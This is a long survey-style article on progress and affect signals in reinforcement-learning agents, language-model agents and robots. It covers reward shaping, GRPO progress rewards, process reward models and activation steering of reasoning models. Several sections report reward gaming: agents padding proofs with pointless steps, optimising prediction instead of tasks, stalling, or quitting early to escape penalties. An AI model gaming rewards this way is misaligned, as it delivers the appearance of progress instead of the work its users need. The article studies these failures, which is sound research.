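The robot that has learned from earlier runs to expect a fast start has no error on the first two steps. An error that recurs in the same direction shifts the value estimate until the error disappears. Broekens makes the same point about fear, which he expects to vanish once the values of the states before a bad outcome fully reflect it.

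Because the reference rate v* is fixed, the rate gap on the first step is still +1 on the thousandth run. If the designer let v* drift toward the robot's usual speed, this signal would fade as well. Conversely, a frozen agent's value estimates no longer update, so its errors could stay positive indefinitely if it worked somewhere easier than where it trained.

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, put a learned and a fixed reference into the same reward:

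f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

The expectation term, r − Q, compares the task's reward with the agent's value estimate for the action. The comparison term, r − ρ, compares that reward with a fixed aspiration level ρ that the designer chooses. The agents learn from f, but the researchers score them on r alone. If r were the progress made on each step, the comparison term would be the schedule reward ΔΦ − v*. But in these simulations, r is zero on most steps and comes mainly from being at a food location.

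In one of the paper's examples, the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it stays at the food, with γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.95. If w₂ and w₃ are both 1, the expectation term is 1 on the first visit and the comparison term is 0.05. As the agent keeps returning, its value estimate settles at 1.04. The expectation term is then −0.04, while the comparison term is still 0.05.

This affects how long an agent waits when the food disappears. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the agent leaves once it values staying less than an untried move, which starts at 0. An agent that learns from r alone gives staying a value of 100. Without food, this value decays toward 0 but never drops below it, so the agent leaves only if it makes a random move. An agent with only the comparison term initially gives staying a value of 5 and leaves after 52 steps. An agent with both terms leaves after 7 steps.

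Dubey and colleagues found large differences in the same direction on a 7 by 7 grid. The table gives average scores for the best version of each agent.

| Task | r alone | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put, and the agent can stay with it (2,500 steps) | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Food stays put, but reaching it sends the agent to a random place (12,500 steps) | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
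| Food moves every 1,250 steps (5,000 steps) | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

The comparison term helps by making the agent explore. Every empty location the agent visits gets a negative value, so locations it hasn't tried look better. The term doesn't change which policy is best, because the agents' lifetimes are fixed. The term is equivalent to raising all the starting values by ρ/(1 − γ), which is 95 in the example, by the same algebra as in Wiewiora's proof. However, Dubey and colleagues report that comparison can't be reduced to optimistic starting values. Their result may depend on which starting values they tried.

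The expectation term can change the best policy. An agent with only this term has an effective discount factor of γ/(1 + w₂), which follows from rearranging its learning rule. With γ = 0.99 and w₂ = 1, the effective discount factor is 0.495, so the agent would prefer a reward of 1 now to a reward of 10 four steps later, which is worth about 0.6 to it. The term that helps an agent leave an empty food location can therefore also make it give up on a distant goal. The best combined agent in the moving-food task had a w₂ of only 0.1, which shortens its horizon much less.

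A badly chosen aspiration level causes other problems. If ρ is −0.1, the agent gets a subjective reward of 0.1 in every empty location, so it has little reason to look further and will most likely never find the food. If ρ is too high, the agent can start to avoid the food. Dubey and colleagues saw this on a larger grid where reaching the food sent the agent back to the start. The start's value had become so low that an agent right next to the food took three steps to reach it instead of one. Lowering ρ by 10% halfway through the agent's life raised the average score in that task from 132 to 145.

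The tasks had no schedule, so being ahead of schedule played no role. The agents also kept learning throughout, which eventually made them leave an empty location.

### Mood as momentum

A series of better-than-expected rewards suggests that conditions are improving, while a single one may be luck. In *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) propose that mood tracks such series. In their model, recent prediction errors add up to a mood, which makes the next rewards seem larger or smaller than they are.

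They give the example of an animal that finds more fruit than expected on several trees in a row, perhaps because spring is coming. Its mood improves, so it overrates the next fruit and raises its expectations faster. In a simplified version of this model, the amount of fruit grows by one piece between visits and the animal's learning rate is 0.5. Without mood, its expectation stays two pieces behind the actual amount. If mood settles at the average perceived surprise, which is 2, and half of it is added to each perceived reward, the expectation stays only one piece behind.

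In models of this kind, mood converges on the rate at which the availability of reward is changing, according to *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* (2026). Steady rewards therefore lead back to a neutral mood, however high they are. An agent that is ahead by the same margin on every run should end up with a neutral mood too. (Aenugu and O'Doherty's goal momentum is different, because it also grows with accrued progress.)

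Human data support the link between happiness and surprise. Eldar and colleagues describe a gambling experiment, repeated on smartphones with 18,420 people, in which happiness depended on whether rewards exceeded expectations rather than on total earnings. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) varied the size of rewards independently of their probability. People had to learn the probability, and their happiness followed the errors in their predictions of it. These experiments didn't test a schedule that differed from people's expectations, so they can't show whether δ or the rate gap is the better formula for affect.

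Mood can also affect how people value things that did not cause it. In another experiment that Eldar and colleagues describe, people played two sets of slot machines with similar odds, and won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune in between. Among participants who reported unstable emotions, those who had won later preferred the machines they played after the win, and those who had lost preferred the ones they played before the loss. An artificial agent with this mechanism might overvalue whichever goal it was pursuing while other things went well.

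If mood has too strong an effect on how good rewards seem, it can reinforce itself. A good mood makes rewards seem better, which causes more good surprises and improves the mood further. Eventually expectations become too high, disappointments follow, and the cycle can reverse, even if the environment never changes.

In this model, mood affects behaviour only through learning, so it would not change a frozen agent's behaviour. *Mood fluctuations shift cost–benefit tradeoffs in economic decisions* (2023) presents an alternative in which mood affects choices directly. The researchers changed people's moods with feedback unrelated to the choices they were making. In a better mood, people were more willing to accept effort, delay or risk for a larger reward. The experiment didn't measure effort on a goal that was ahead of schedule, so it doesn't contradict Carver and Scheier's prediction of coasting.

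### The missing experiment

Engineers have connected affect-like signals to almost every part of a learning agent. In the 52 papers that Moerland and colleagues reviewed, the signal could add to the reward, become part of the state, adjust settings such as the learning rate, or influence the choice of action. In other agents, it served only as a display for people or a way to study emotion.

Many of these papers report that emotional agents learned faster or scored higher. But Moerland and colleagues warn in their survey that two groups of researchers gave their emotional agents, but not the comparison agents, an estimate of the distance to the goal. One signal based on such an estimate is 1/(1 + d), where d is the estimated distance. It rises from 0.2 at four steps from the goal to 0.5 at one step. An agent that learns faster with this signal may simply be benefiting from the extra information.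 They also found no group that had reused another's test scenario, so it is hard to tell how general the benefits are.

No published experiment appears to have trained an agent with a signal that it is ahead of schedule and then measured whether it coasted, switched goals or gave up. Such an experiment may exist under another name, since psychologists, roboticists and machine-learning researchers use different terms for these concepts.

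The closest studies mostly concern agents that are doing badly. Moerland and colleagues describe robots by Tsankova (2002) and by Hasson and colleagues (2011) that switch to another behaviour when their frustration is high. Hasson's group derived frustration from a lack of progress. The researchers built in the switching rule, so these studies can't show whether it would emerge from training, and a rule for frustration doesn't determine what a robot should do when it is ahead. In EMA, a model that Li and colleagues describe, assessments of progress help determine whether an agent maintains, adjusts or abandons a goal. EMA's designers also specified how these assessments affect decisions.

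The survey's most relevant result comes from Williams and colleagues (2015), who trained two signals in a robot's navigation system and named them only after training. One signal responded positively to progress and control, and negatively to pain and uncertainty. When it was high, the robot sped up. This is the opposite of coasting, but the signal didn't depend on progress alone, and making progress isn't the same as being ahead. The result also doesn't show whether the robot would have given up its destination for a second goal.

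A direct test would give agents two goals, a penalty for effort and a deadline. Experimenters could train one group with its lead, meaning how far it is ahead of schedule, as an input and another with leads copied from unrelated runs, then freeze both. In the test, they would change only the milestone that counts as being on schedule, keeping the remaining work and the deadline the same. An agent that had merely learned when effort is useful should behave the same whether the milestone puts it ahead or behind. If an agent eased off or switched goals when the milestone put it ahead, the lead itself would be the cause. Repeating the test with agents trained on the lead as a reward would show whether that has a different effect from providing it as an input.

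## Training experiments: progress rewards in language-model agents and robots

A language-model agent works in turns. In each turn it writes text, usually including a command, and the harness runs the command and returns the result. A long task can take dozens of turns, and often a program checks only the final result. Engineers have added progress rewards to such tasks mainly because an agent trained on the completion reward alone may never start learning.

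### When every attempt fails

Many engineers train these agents with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The agent attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the rewards of the whole group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A tiny constant in the denominator avoids division by zero. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative advantage less probable. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group.

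On long tasks, all the attempts in a group usually fail, which leaves the agent with nothing to learn from. *TEV* (Hu, Pramanick et al., 2026) considers an agent that succeeds in 5% of its attempts and receives 1 for success and 0 for failure. All eight attempts in a group fail with probability 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66, so the agent learns nothing from about 66% of groups. If it succeeds in only 1% of attempts, the share is 92%. Even with 16 attempts per group, 44% of groups still fail completely at a success rate of 5%.

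The 27-billion-parameter model solved about 3% of its training tasks before training. If all the tasks were equally hard, all eight attempts would fail in 77% of groups. The real share would be higher because the tasks differ in difficulty and attempts at the hardest ones almost always fail.

A group with one success and seven failures is only slightly more useful than a group with no successes. The seven failures all receive the same negative advantage, so the algorithm treats an attempt that nearly worked the same as one that did nothing. Li and Shi (2026) point out in *RLVP* that groups in which every attempt succeeds are as uninformative as groups in which every attempt fails.

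### A progress score built from the answer

Rewarding partial work requires knowing how much of it is correct. Hu and colleagues made this possible by building tasks from a known answer. In one task, a program generates a clean retail database, writes the data to files and damages them in known ways, such as by duplicating or deleting records. The agent receives only the damaged files and has to rebuild the database. Because the program has the correct state after each stage of the work, it can grade an unfinished database exactly.

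Hu and colleagues built 1,170 such environments in seven fields, from software engineering to quantum computing. A typical environment has eight graded milestones, and Φ is a weighted average of their scores. No milestone can score higher than the lowest-scoring milestone it depends on, so correct totals computed from a wrong table earn nothing. Φ falls when the agent destroys correct work. They also tried 14 ways of cheating, such as submitting empty files, and accepted an environment only if all of them scored zero.

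The reward for an attempt is

R = (1 if the agent submits a correct result, otherwise 0) + λΦ(final state)

with λ = 0.25 in every run. Hu and colleagues did not tune this weight. During the attempt, each turn receives λ times the change in Φ, and these changes add up to λΦ because every attempt starts at zero.

The algorithm credits each turn with its own reward plus all later rewards. For example, an attempt might bring the database to Φ = 0.69, then overwrite a correct table and end at 0.26. The first turn gets 0.25 × 0.26 ≈ 0.07, while the turn that overwrote the table gets 0.25 × (0.26 − 0.69) ≈ −0.11. The algorithm then subtracts the average credit for the same turn number in the other attempts.

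Strict potential-based shaping would set the potential Φ to zero at the end of an episode. Hu and colleagues keep its final value, because otherwise all failed attempts would again have the same total reward. Keeping it gives the agent a second objective, to leave unfinished work in as good a state as possible.

The researchers tested the score Φ on 12 versions of the database task, with eight attempts per version by the untrained model and eight by the trained one. None of the 192 attempts earned the completion reward, but Φ varied within every group of eight. In one of the trained model's groups, the model submitted an incomplete database in two attempts and ran out of context, the limited amount of text it can handle in one attempt, in five. In the remaining attempt, it built a complete database but never submitted it.

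That last attempt earned 0.25 instead of 1.25, but 0.25 was still the highest reward in its group. An algorithm that credits whole attempts would therefore reinforce everything in it, including the failure to submit. Crediting each turn separately reduces this problem, because any turns after the database was complete earned nothing.

### What the training achieved

Hu and colleagues tested the trained models on 18 computing and mathematics tasks from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, with five attempts per task. The 27-billion-parameter model succeeded in 16% of attempts, up from 12% before training, and solved five tasks at least once, up from three. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 also solved five, but they succeeded in 28% of attempts.

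On 18 tasks from a separate benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, the success rate rose from 4% to 10%. The training environments cover the same fields as these tasks, but no eight-word sequence appears in both.

These gains come from new training data as well as from the progress reward. To separate the two effects, Hu and colleagues trained a smaller, 9-billion-parameter model on the same environments with different rewards. The scores in the table include credit for partial work.

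| Reward in training | Average score | Average of best scores in five attempts | Tasks solved at least once | GPU-hours per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1 of 18 | – |
| Completion only | 0.25 | 0.32 | 1 of 18 | 16.7 |
| Completion and change in Φ | 0.29 | 0.40 | 2 of 18 | 9.0 |
| Same, but with one average for all turns | 0.28 | 0.35 | 1 of 18 | 10.9 |
| Completion and level of Φ | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1 of 18 | 9.7 |

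With the completion reward alone, the model did not improve, and each training step took almost twice as much computing time. The training software discards groups with equal rewards and draws new ones, which takes a lot of computing time when most groups fail.

The progress reward clearly made training more efficient, and it raised scores for partial progress. The evidence that it helped the model finish tasks is much weaker. The share of attempts that fully succeeded rose from 6% to 7%, or about one more success in 90 attempts. The paper also reports only one training run for each reward. A reward for partial progress could easily raise those scores more than the number of completed tasks.

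The fourth row compares each turn's credit with an average over whole attempts. Late turns then look worse than average because little progress is left to make. At Φ = 0.9, an agent can earn at most 0.025 more unless it submits a correct result. Comparing late turns with other late turns avoids this penalty.

The last row comes closest to testing for stalling in this study. Hu and colleagues report that when they rewarded the level of Φ, attempts became longer and more of them ran out of context before submitting. They attribute this to repeated rewards for states with a high Φ. But they don't report how many attempts were affected, and the larger model already ran out of context in 52% of its attempts on the training tasks before any training.

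This variant also changed γ from 1 to 0, so each turn received credit only for its own reward. Prolonging an attempt therefore added nothing to a turn's credit, so survival bias alone can't explain the result. Training may still have reinforced idle turns, because running a harmless command when the database is at Φ = 0.9 earns as much as submitting the database with a mistake in it. Rewarding the level with γ = 1 would show whether the change in γ mattered.

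### Partial progress against a chance of completion

A successful attempt earns a reward of 1.25 and a failed one at most 0.25. But as with the bonuses in *ELLA*, an agent can still expect more reward from a safe partial result than from a risky attempt at full success.

Suppose the database has reached Φ = 0.9, and the agent can remove the last fault only by rebuilding the database from scratch. The rebuild has a 10% chance of success and otherwise leaves nothing usable. Leaving the database alone earns 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, while rebuilding earns 0.1 × 1.25 = 0.125 on average, so the agent should stop with the work unfinished. With only a completion reward, stopping would earn 0 and rebuilding would earn 0.1 on average, so the agent should rebuild.

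Under the progress reward, the rebuild is worthwhile when its chance of success exceeds 0.225/1.25 = 18%. In their appendix, Hu and colleagues derive a general limit, which means that with λ = 0.25 the progress reward can favour the less successful of two policies only if their success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points. Even then, the less successful policy must leave much better work behind when it fails.

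The required chance depends on λ and on what a failed rebuild leaves behind:

| Φ after a failed rebuild | Chance needed, λ = 0.05 | Chance needed, λ = 0.25 | Chance needed, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3% | 18% | 45% |
| 0.69 | 1.0% | 4.9% | 16% |
| 0.9 | above 0% | above 0% | above 0% |

The agent in the last row makes a backup first, so it risks nothing and any chance of success is worth taking. The progress reward therefore discourages further work only when that work endangers what the agent has already done.

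Stopping at 0.9 is a mistake if an incomplete database is useless to the user, because the agent abandons a goal it should keep. But if the user could fix the last fault by hand, the completion-only reward is worse, because it makes the agent destroy a nearly finished database for a 10% chance of success.

Hu and colleagues argue that any distortion of this kind would show up in their success rates. A common distortion would, but an average over 18 tasks could hide a rarer one if the progress reward helped on most tasks and hurt on a few with a risky last step.

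### How a small reward can take over

Reducing λ may not help if the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When every attempt in a group fails, the progress reward alone determines the advantages, however small its weight. For example, four failed attempts with progress rewards of 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 have advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and these would be the same if the rewards were ten times smaller.

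*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how much damage a progress reward can do. Wang trained language models on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, with a reward of 10 for success. The agents also had to predict their next observation, and received 0.1 times the change in their prediction accuracy. This could add at most 0.1 per episode, or 1% of the reward for success.

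The agents learned to predict almost perfectly but almost stopped completing tasks. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and success ended at 0% or 1% each time. When he removed only the division by the standard deviation, success returned to the level of agents trained without the extra reward. The paper is a single-author preprint, but Wang registered some of its predictions before the runs finished.

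These agents learned to be predictable instead of useful. This resembles stalling but isn't quite the same, because the agents were rewarded for changes in accuracy and earned nothing more by staying at perfect accuracy.

Hu and colleagues cite this result and argue that their own reward is safe because Φ measures exact progress toward the correct answer. That difference is probably important. But their appendix describes computing advantages by subtracting the group mean and doesn't mention the division. If they left it out, that could also be part of the reason their reward is safe.

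Even with an exact Φ, an algorithm that divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards can train the wrong behaviour. In the rebuild example with λ = 0.01, rebuilding earns 0.101 on average and stopping earns 0.009. If four attempts in a group of eight stop and four rebuild, all four rebuilds fail 66% of the time. Stopping then gets an advantage of +1 and rebuilding gets −1, even though their rewards differ by only 0.009. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the advantage is still about 1.0 higher for stopping, so the algorithm trains the agent to stop, although rebuilding earns over ten times as much on average. Subtracting the mean without dividing would favour rebuilding.

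### Penalising agents that make no progress

When every attempt in a group fails, a progress reward can help only if some attempts get further than others. Li and Shi found that on hard tasks, often none of the attempts reaches even partial success. They also argue that software can detect a bad move, such as deleting a database, much more easily than it can confirm progress.

A designer might therefore penalise turns that achieve nothing. Li and Shi warn against this, because the easiest way for an agent to avoid unproductive turns is to take no turns at all. For example, suppose success earns a reward of 1, each unproductive turn has a penalty of 0.01, and an agent with a 5% chance of success expects 40 such turns. Continuing is then worth 0.05 − 0.40 = −0.35, while quitting at once is worth 0. This is termination bias again, and it is most harmful early in training, when success is rare.

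In one experiment, training with penalties and no completion reward reduced success to zero in every run. The recommended method keeps the completion reward, penalises only specific harmful actions, and rewards the corresponding correct action, such as checking a condition before acting.

In one experiment on TerminalBench, a 4-billion-parameter model received a penalty for destructive commands. Harmful actions fell from 3.7 to 0.7 per attempt, while productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13, so the agent didn't avoid penalties by doing nothing. It solved about 10% of the tasks, compared with 12% without the penalty, a difference within the variation between runs. The agent took about three times as many productive actions without solving more tasks, which could be a sign of useful persistence or of over-persistence. These results don't show which.

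### Learned scores for steps

For many tasks, nobody has a complete answer to grade unfinished work against. Designers have often used a process reward model instead, a network trained to score each step of a solution.

Adding up these scores lets a model raise its total with pointless steps. If three steps of a mathematical proof score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the total is 2.6. Ten correct but pointless restatements that score 0.95 each raise it to 12.1. Gao and colleagues described this kind of exploitation in 2024, in models that repeated worthless steps.

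Setlur and colleagues proposed in the same year to reward a step for how much it changes the chance of success, which amounts to using that chance as Φ. A step that raises the chance from 30% to 50% earns 0.2, and one that only restates earlier work earns nothing. Repetition brings no reward as long as the estimates are accurate, but an agent can still earn reward from steps that raise the network's estimate without raising the actual chance of success.

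In 2025, Cheng and colleagues suggested using the lowest step score instead of the sum. The proof above then scores 0.8 with or without the restatements, so the agent has one less reason to stall. However, if the score covers the whole solution, a proof with a step at 0.2 scores at most 0.2 even if the next step corrects the mistake, which gives the agent one less reason to repair errors.

Wang tested a version of the progress principle by rewarding improvements in prediction accuracy. Training did not collapse, but the reward kept performance down because the agent never stopped receiving it. This is limited evidence against the principle, since the reward measured progress at prediction, not at the task.

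Several methods from 2026 are designed to avoid using a model trained to score each step. *TRACE* (2026) computes a temporal-difference signal each time the agent uses a tool, such as a search engine, but the main training target is still the check of the final answer. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) checks each of the agent's moves in a game with a program that can solve the game. Its results depend on a reliable solver, which open-ended tasks usually lack.

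For tasks without an answer key, *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) derives credit for each turn from signals of how reliable the final answers are. An agent trained this way could earn progress rewards on the way to a wrong answer if those signals were wrong. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) criticises rewards for single tool calls because they don't account for broader progress and may impair training. It uses a formal language to check the agent's work at several levels.

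### Progress estimates for robots

A robot usually has to judge its progress from camera images. Researchers often train a network to do this using videos of successful demonstrations, with the fraction of the video elapsed as the measure of progress. In a 20-second video, the frame at 12 seconds gets a label of 0.6.

A network trained only on videos of successful attempts, with progress labels that rise over time, has no examples of progress falling. If the robot drops a cup while moving it to a shelf, the network's progress estimate may keep rising, and the robot may be rewarded for the action that caused the drop. Adding videos of failures doesn't help if their labels also rise over time.

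*Event2Reward* trains its progress model on time labels from ordinary successful runs and on comparisons of a robot's progress at different moments. For example, it is hard to say whether a robot that has just dropped a cup should score 0.3 or 0.4, but it has clearly made less progress than just before the drop or after it picks the cup up again. Human annotators and a language model marked stalls, setbacks and recoveries in recordings of real robots.

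To test the comparisons, the researchers trained policies on four simulated tasks and averaged the success rate over training. The average was 36.7% with time labels and comparisons, and 19.6% with time labels alone. Adding judgements about which of two whole attempts was better to the time labels instead gave 19.4%, so information about whole attempts did not replace information about the moment of the setback.

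Training on comparisons alone did not work either. That model distinguished more setbacks correctly than the others, but its estimates varied by only about 0.002 within an attempt, so the progress reward was almost zero. The model trained on both comparisons and time labels got 54% of the test comparisons right, up from 42% with time labels alone, but evidently still missed many setbacks.

Across 40 simulated tasks, the full method averaged 62.5% success, compared with 44.4% for the completion reward alone. On real robots, after 30 minutes of training, success rates were 60% versus 23% on tasks such as inserting a plug, and 90% versus 67% on simpler manipulation tasks.

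The method uses the shaping formula with a final potential of zero, so wrong estimates should slow learning without changing the best policy, as long as the state includes the recent images the model sees. The researchers compared the policies after fixed amounts of training, so higher success may mainly reflect faster learning.

Many robots in the recordings recovered from a setback, but the tests of the new policies report only success and learning speed. They don't show whether robots trained with the progress reward were more likely to pick up a dropped cup, because a robot that drops the cup and recovers counts as successful, just like one that never drops anything.

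A progress model might also mistakenly give high ratings to scenes that a robot reaches while exploring but that appear in no demonstration. In *ProgAgent*, Tan, Adineera and Kim (2026) train a model to predict both progress and its own uncertainty. As the robot practises, they push the model's predictions toward zero progress and high uncertainty for the robot's own experience, and toward the correct progress for expert videos.

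This makes it harder for the robot to earn rewards in strange situations, but the correction applies to everything the robot does, including good attempts. As the robot starts acting like the expert, the two parts of the training pull the same predictions in opposite directions. A useful route that no expert took may also look like no progress, which could discourage the robot from trying another way after a setback.

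Tan and colleagues report faster learning and much less forgetting than with other methods. Forgetting here means losing an old skill while training on a new one. A robot that forgets how to open a drawer hasn't abandoned the goal of opening it, so these results concern memory across tasks rather than whether a robot keeps pursuing a goal during a task.

### Tasks written as logical formulas

Some tasks allow an exact definition of progress without any learning. A designer can specify them in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. A program then converts the formula into a diagram of stages and measures how far each stage is from completion.

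Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2024), in *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of how such rewards can go wrong. A robot on a grid has 25 steps to collect a blue flag and an orange flag, in either order, without touching a yellow one. Touching the yellow flag ends the episode. The progression reward is 1 for each of the two flags collected, with γ = 0.9 and no separate reward for completion.

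One policy collects the blue flag on step 10 and then runs out of time, for a return of 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39. Another collects the orange flag on step 16 and the blue one on step 20, for a return of 0.9¹⁵ + 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.34. The robot should therefore collect only the one early flag, although it could collect both. A completion reward of 0.35 would be enough to give collecting both flags the higher return.

Kwon and colleagues also tried a hybrid reward, which penalizes every step that leaves the robot at the same stage. With this reward, the best of their three policies walks straight to the yellow flag and fails after five steps, because failure ends the penalties.

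| Policy | Progression | Hybrid | Adaptive progression | Adaptive hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collects one flag early, then runs out of time | 0.39 | −1.15 | 0.39 | −0.52 |
| Collects both flags | 0.34 | −1.33 | 13.85 | 12.97 |
| Touches the yellow flag on step 5 | 0 | −0.69 | 0 | −0.35 |

The last two columns show the remedy after one update. The training software regularly checks how often the robot completes the task. If the success rate is too low, the software raises the reward for advancing beyond the best stage the current policy reaches. In the example, the reward for the second flag rises from 1 to 101, which makes collecting both flags by far the best policy. The adaptive hybrid reward also shrinks the step penalty at each update.

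One update may not be enough if the robot can't complete the task. In the last column, failing immediately still earns a higher return than collecting one flag. A second update with the same settings raises the return for one flag to about 0.37, while failing immediately earns about −0.01. Kwon and colleagues prove that some number of updates makes an optimal policy reach the furthest possible stage.

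This strong reward for completion can make a robot take large risks. Suppose one route reliably leads to a single flag, and another leads to both flags with probability p and otherwise to none. Without discounting, the risky route is better when p is above 50% under the original progression reward, and when p is above about 1% after the update. The reward in *TEV* is much more favourable to partial results than the updated reward, with a threshold of 18% in the database example.

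In experiments with simulated offices, taxis and robots, the adaptive rewards generally led to faster learning and better final policies than the alternatives. An exception was an office with random movement errors, where the robot learned to fetch coffee from a nearby place, which made the rest of its route longer.

### What the studies measured

Most of these studies measured whether agents succeeded, and only a few recorded anything about how they kept going or stopped.

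| Study | Main measures | Closest measure of persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Success and graded partial work | Longer attempts and more context overruns with the level reward, without counts |
| Wang | Success and prediction accuracy | None |
| Li and Shi | Success and rule violations | Productive actions per attempt |
| *Event2Reward* | Success and learning speed | None |
| Tan and colleagues | Performance and forgetting across tasks | None |
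| Kwon and colleagues | Success and number of subtasks completed | None |

None of these experiments included a schedule or a second goal, so they couldn't test whether being ahead makes an agent coast or switch goals. Stalling and abandonment would have been easier to detect, especially in *TEV*, where a program could grade the work after every turn. But running out of context doesn't by itself show that an agent was stalling, since it may have been working steadily on a task too long to fit.

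Kwon and colleagues came close to testing over-persistence when they made some goals impossible, for example by blocking the office to which a robot had to deliver coffee and mail. The robot could still earn credit for collecting the coffee and mail, but it would then get the same score whether it stopped or kept pushing against the blocked office until time ran out.

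## Experiments on trained models: reading and altering internal progress signals

To find out why an agent continues or stops, researchers can look for a progress signal in a frozen language model's activations and change that signal directly. They can also change the information about its budget or deadline in the model's input.

### Probes and steering

As a language model processes each token (a word or part of a word), every layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to estimate some quantity from these activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so its estimate is θ·h, where h is the list of activations and θ is the list of weights.

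For example, suppose a layer has only two activations, h = (2, 1), and a probe for progress has the weights θ = (0.3, −0.1). The estimate is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, or halfway. The weights also define a direction. Steering adds a multiple α of this direction to the activations while the model runs, so h becomes h + αθ. With α = 2, the activations become (2.6, 0.8) and the estimate rises to 0.7.

An accurate probe shows that a model's activations contain information about progress, but the model may not use it. For example, words like "therefore" may be more common near the end of a solution, so a probe could estimate progress from traces of recent words even if nothing in the network depends on that estimate. To test whether the model uses this information, researchers can steer it by changing the activations, then check whether its behaviour changes too.

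Steering experiments need a control, because a large enough push in any direction can disrupt a network. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) therefore compares its steering directions with random directions of the same length. Even if steering along a direction changes behaviour, that direction may play no part in the model's normal operation. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much is Left?* that researchers would have to remove the natural activity along the direction, or replace it with activity from another run, to show that it does play a part.

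### Progress through reasoning

Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, studied two models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, with 32 billion and 8 billion parameters, that write out their thinking before answering. They collected solutions to mathematics problems and labelled every token with its relative position, so the 300th token of a 1,000-token chain of thought was labelled 0.3. A linear probe on the models' final layer predicted these labels on new problems about as well as a small neural network did.

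The label measures how much of the text has passed, not how much of the problem the model has solved. Time labels in robot videos have the same weakness. But the probe's estimate often dropped when the model began to check its work or try another approach, so the probe isn't simply counting tokens.

Steering the estimate upward shortened the models' reasoning. In one example, the larger model had to count the ways to seat eight people at a round table with three of them sitting together. With steering, it gave the correct answer, 720, after 806 tokens, whereas without steering it kept generating doubts about its reasoning and had not finished after 2,048.

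The effect on accuracy is harder to interpret because the researchers limited the number of tokens, and solutions that reached the limit usually contained no answer. The table shows the results for competition mathematics. The number of wrong answers is the paper's count of answered problems minus its count of correct ones.

| Model | Token limit | Correct: unsteered | Correct: steered | Wrong: unsteered | Wrong: steered |
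|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 512 | 36 | 100 | 2 | 6 |
| 32 billion | 1,024 | 154 | 201 | 2 | 12 |
| 32 billion | 2,048 | 278 | 284 | 2 | 12 |
| 8 billion | 512 | 6 | 26 | 0 | 4 |
| 8 billion | 1,024 | 47 | 70 | 7 | 7 |
| 8 billion | 2,048 | 112 | 102 | 10 | 11 |

Under the tightest limit, steering helped a lot, probably because more solutions reached an answer in time. Under the loosest limit, the gain almost disappeared for the larger model and became a small loss for the smaller one. (The smaller model often left out the required box around its answer, so the counts miss some correct solutions.)

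Eisenstadt and colleagues also combined steering with an instruction to be concise. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the larger model gave 316 correct answers and 5 wrong ones with the instruction alone, and 300 correct and 37 wrong when steering was added. The researchers conclude that steering doesn't increase the error rate, which is roughly true under the tightest limit but not in this comparison.

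Steering seems to make the model commit to an answer sooner, whether or not it has reasoned enough. In the seating problem, this fixed something like over-persistence. Elsewhere, it may have cut off reasoning that would have corrected a mistake. In both cases the model still answers the question, so neither is abandonment. Researchers could distinguish useful stops from premature ones by removing the steering when the model stops, making it continue, and checking whether its answer improves.

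It is also unclear whether the model relies on this direction to track its progress. Eisenstadt and colleagues added it after the last attention layer, the last layer that carries information between tokens, so adding it directly changes only the choice of the next token. Steering might just favour words that are common near the end of a solution. They compared steering with the unsteered model, the concise instruction and choosing the shortest of five samples, but not with adding a random direction.

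Merzouk and colleagues trained probes to estimate how many tokens a model has left to write in its answer. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school mathematics problems, the average error was 37 tokens, compared with 70 for always guessing the median. Before the model wrote its first word, a probe could predict the answer's total length with an error of 42 tokens, compared with 59 for guessing the median. The length and wording of the prompt alone were enough to get about half of that improvement.

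When another model, Qwen3-4B, wrote "Wait", the probe's estimate of the remaining length rose by 73 tokens on average, while it hardly changed at comparable points without that word. The model may have been revising its own estimate after detecting a mistake, but Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that the probe might just have learned to react to the word itself.

They also steered Llama-3.1-8B along its direction at one layer. Answers averaged 227 tokens without steering, 155 with a push toward shorter answers and 283 with a push toward longer ones. They chose this layer after trying three. At one of the others, a push meant to lengthen answers shortened them. They didn't check whether the steered answers were correct, and they didn't test a random direction.

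A method in *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) comes closer to measuring progress itself. It generates several continuations of one partial solution and separates those that make progress from those that don't. The steering direction is the difference between the two groups' activations. All the continuations start from the same point, so their position in the text can't explain the difference. This difference resembles a change in Φ, but there is still no schedule to compare it with.

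### Directions named after emotions

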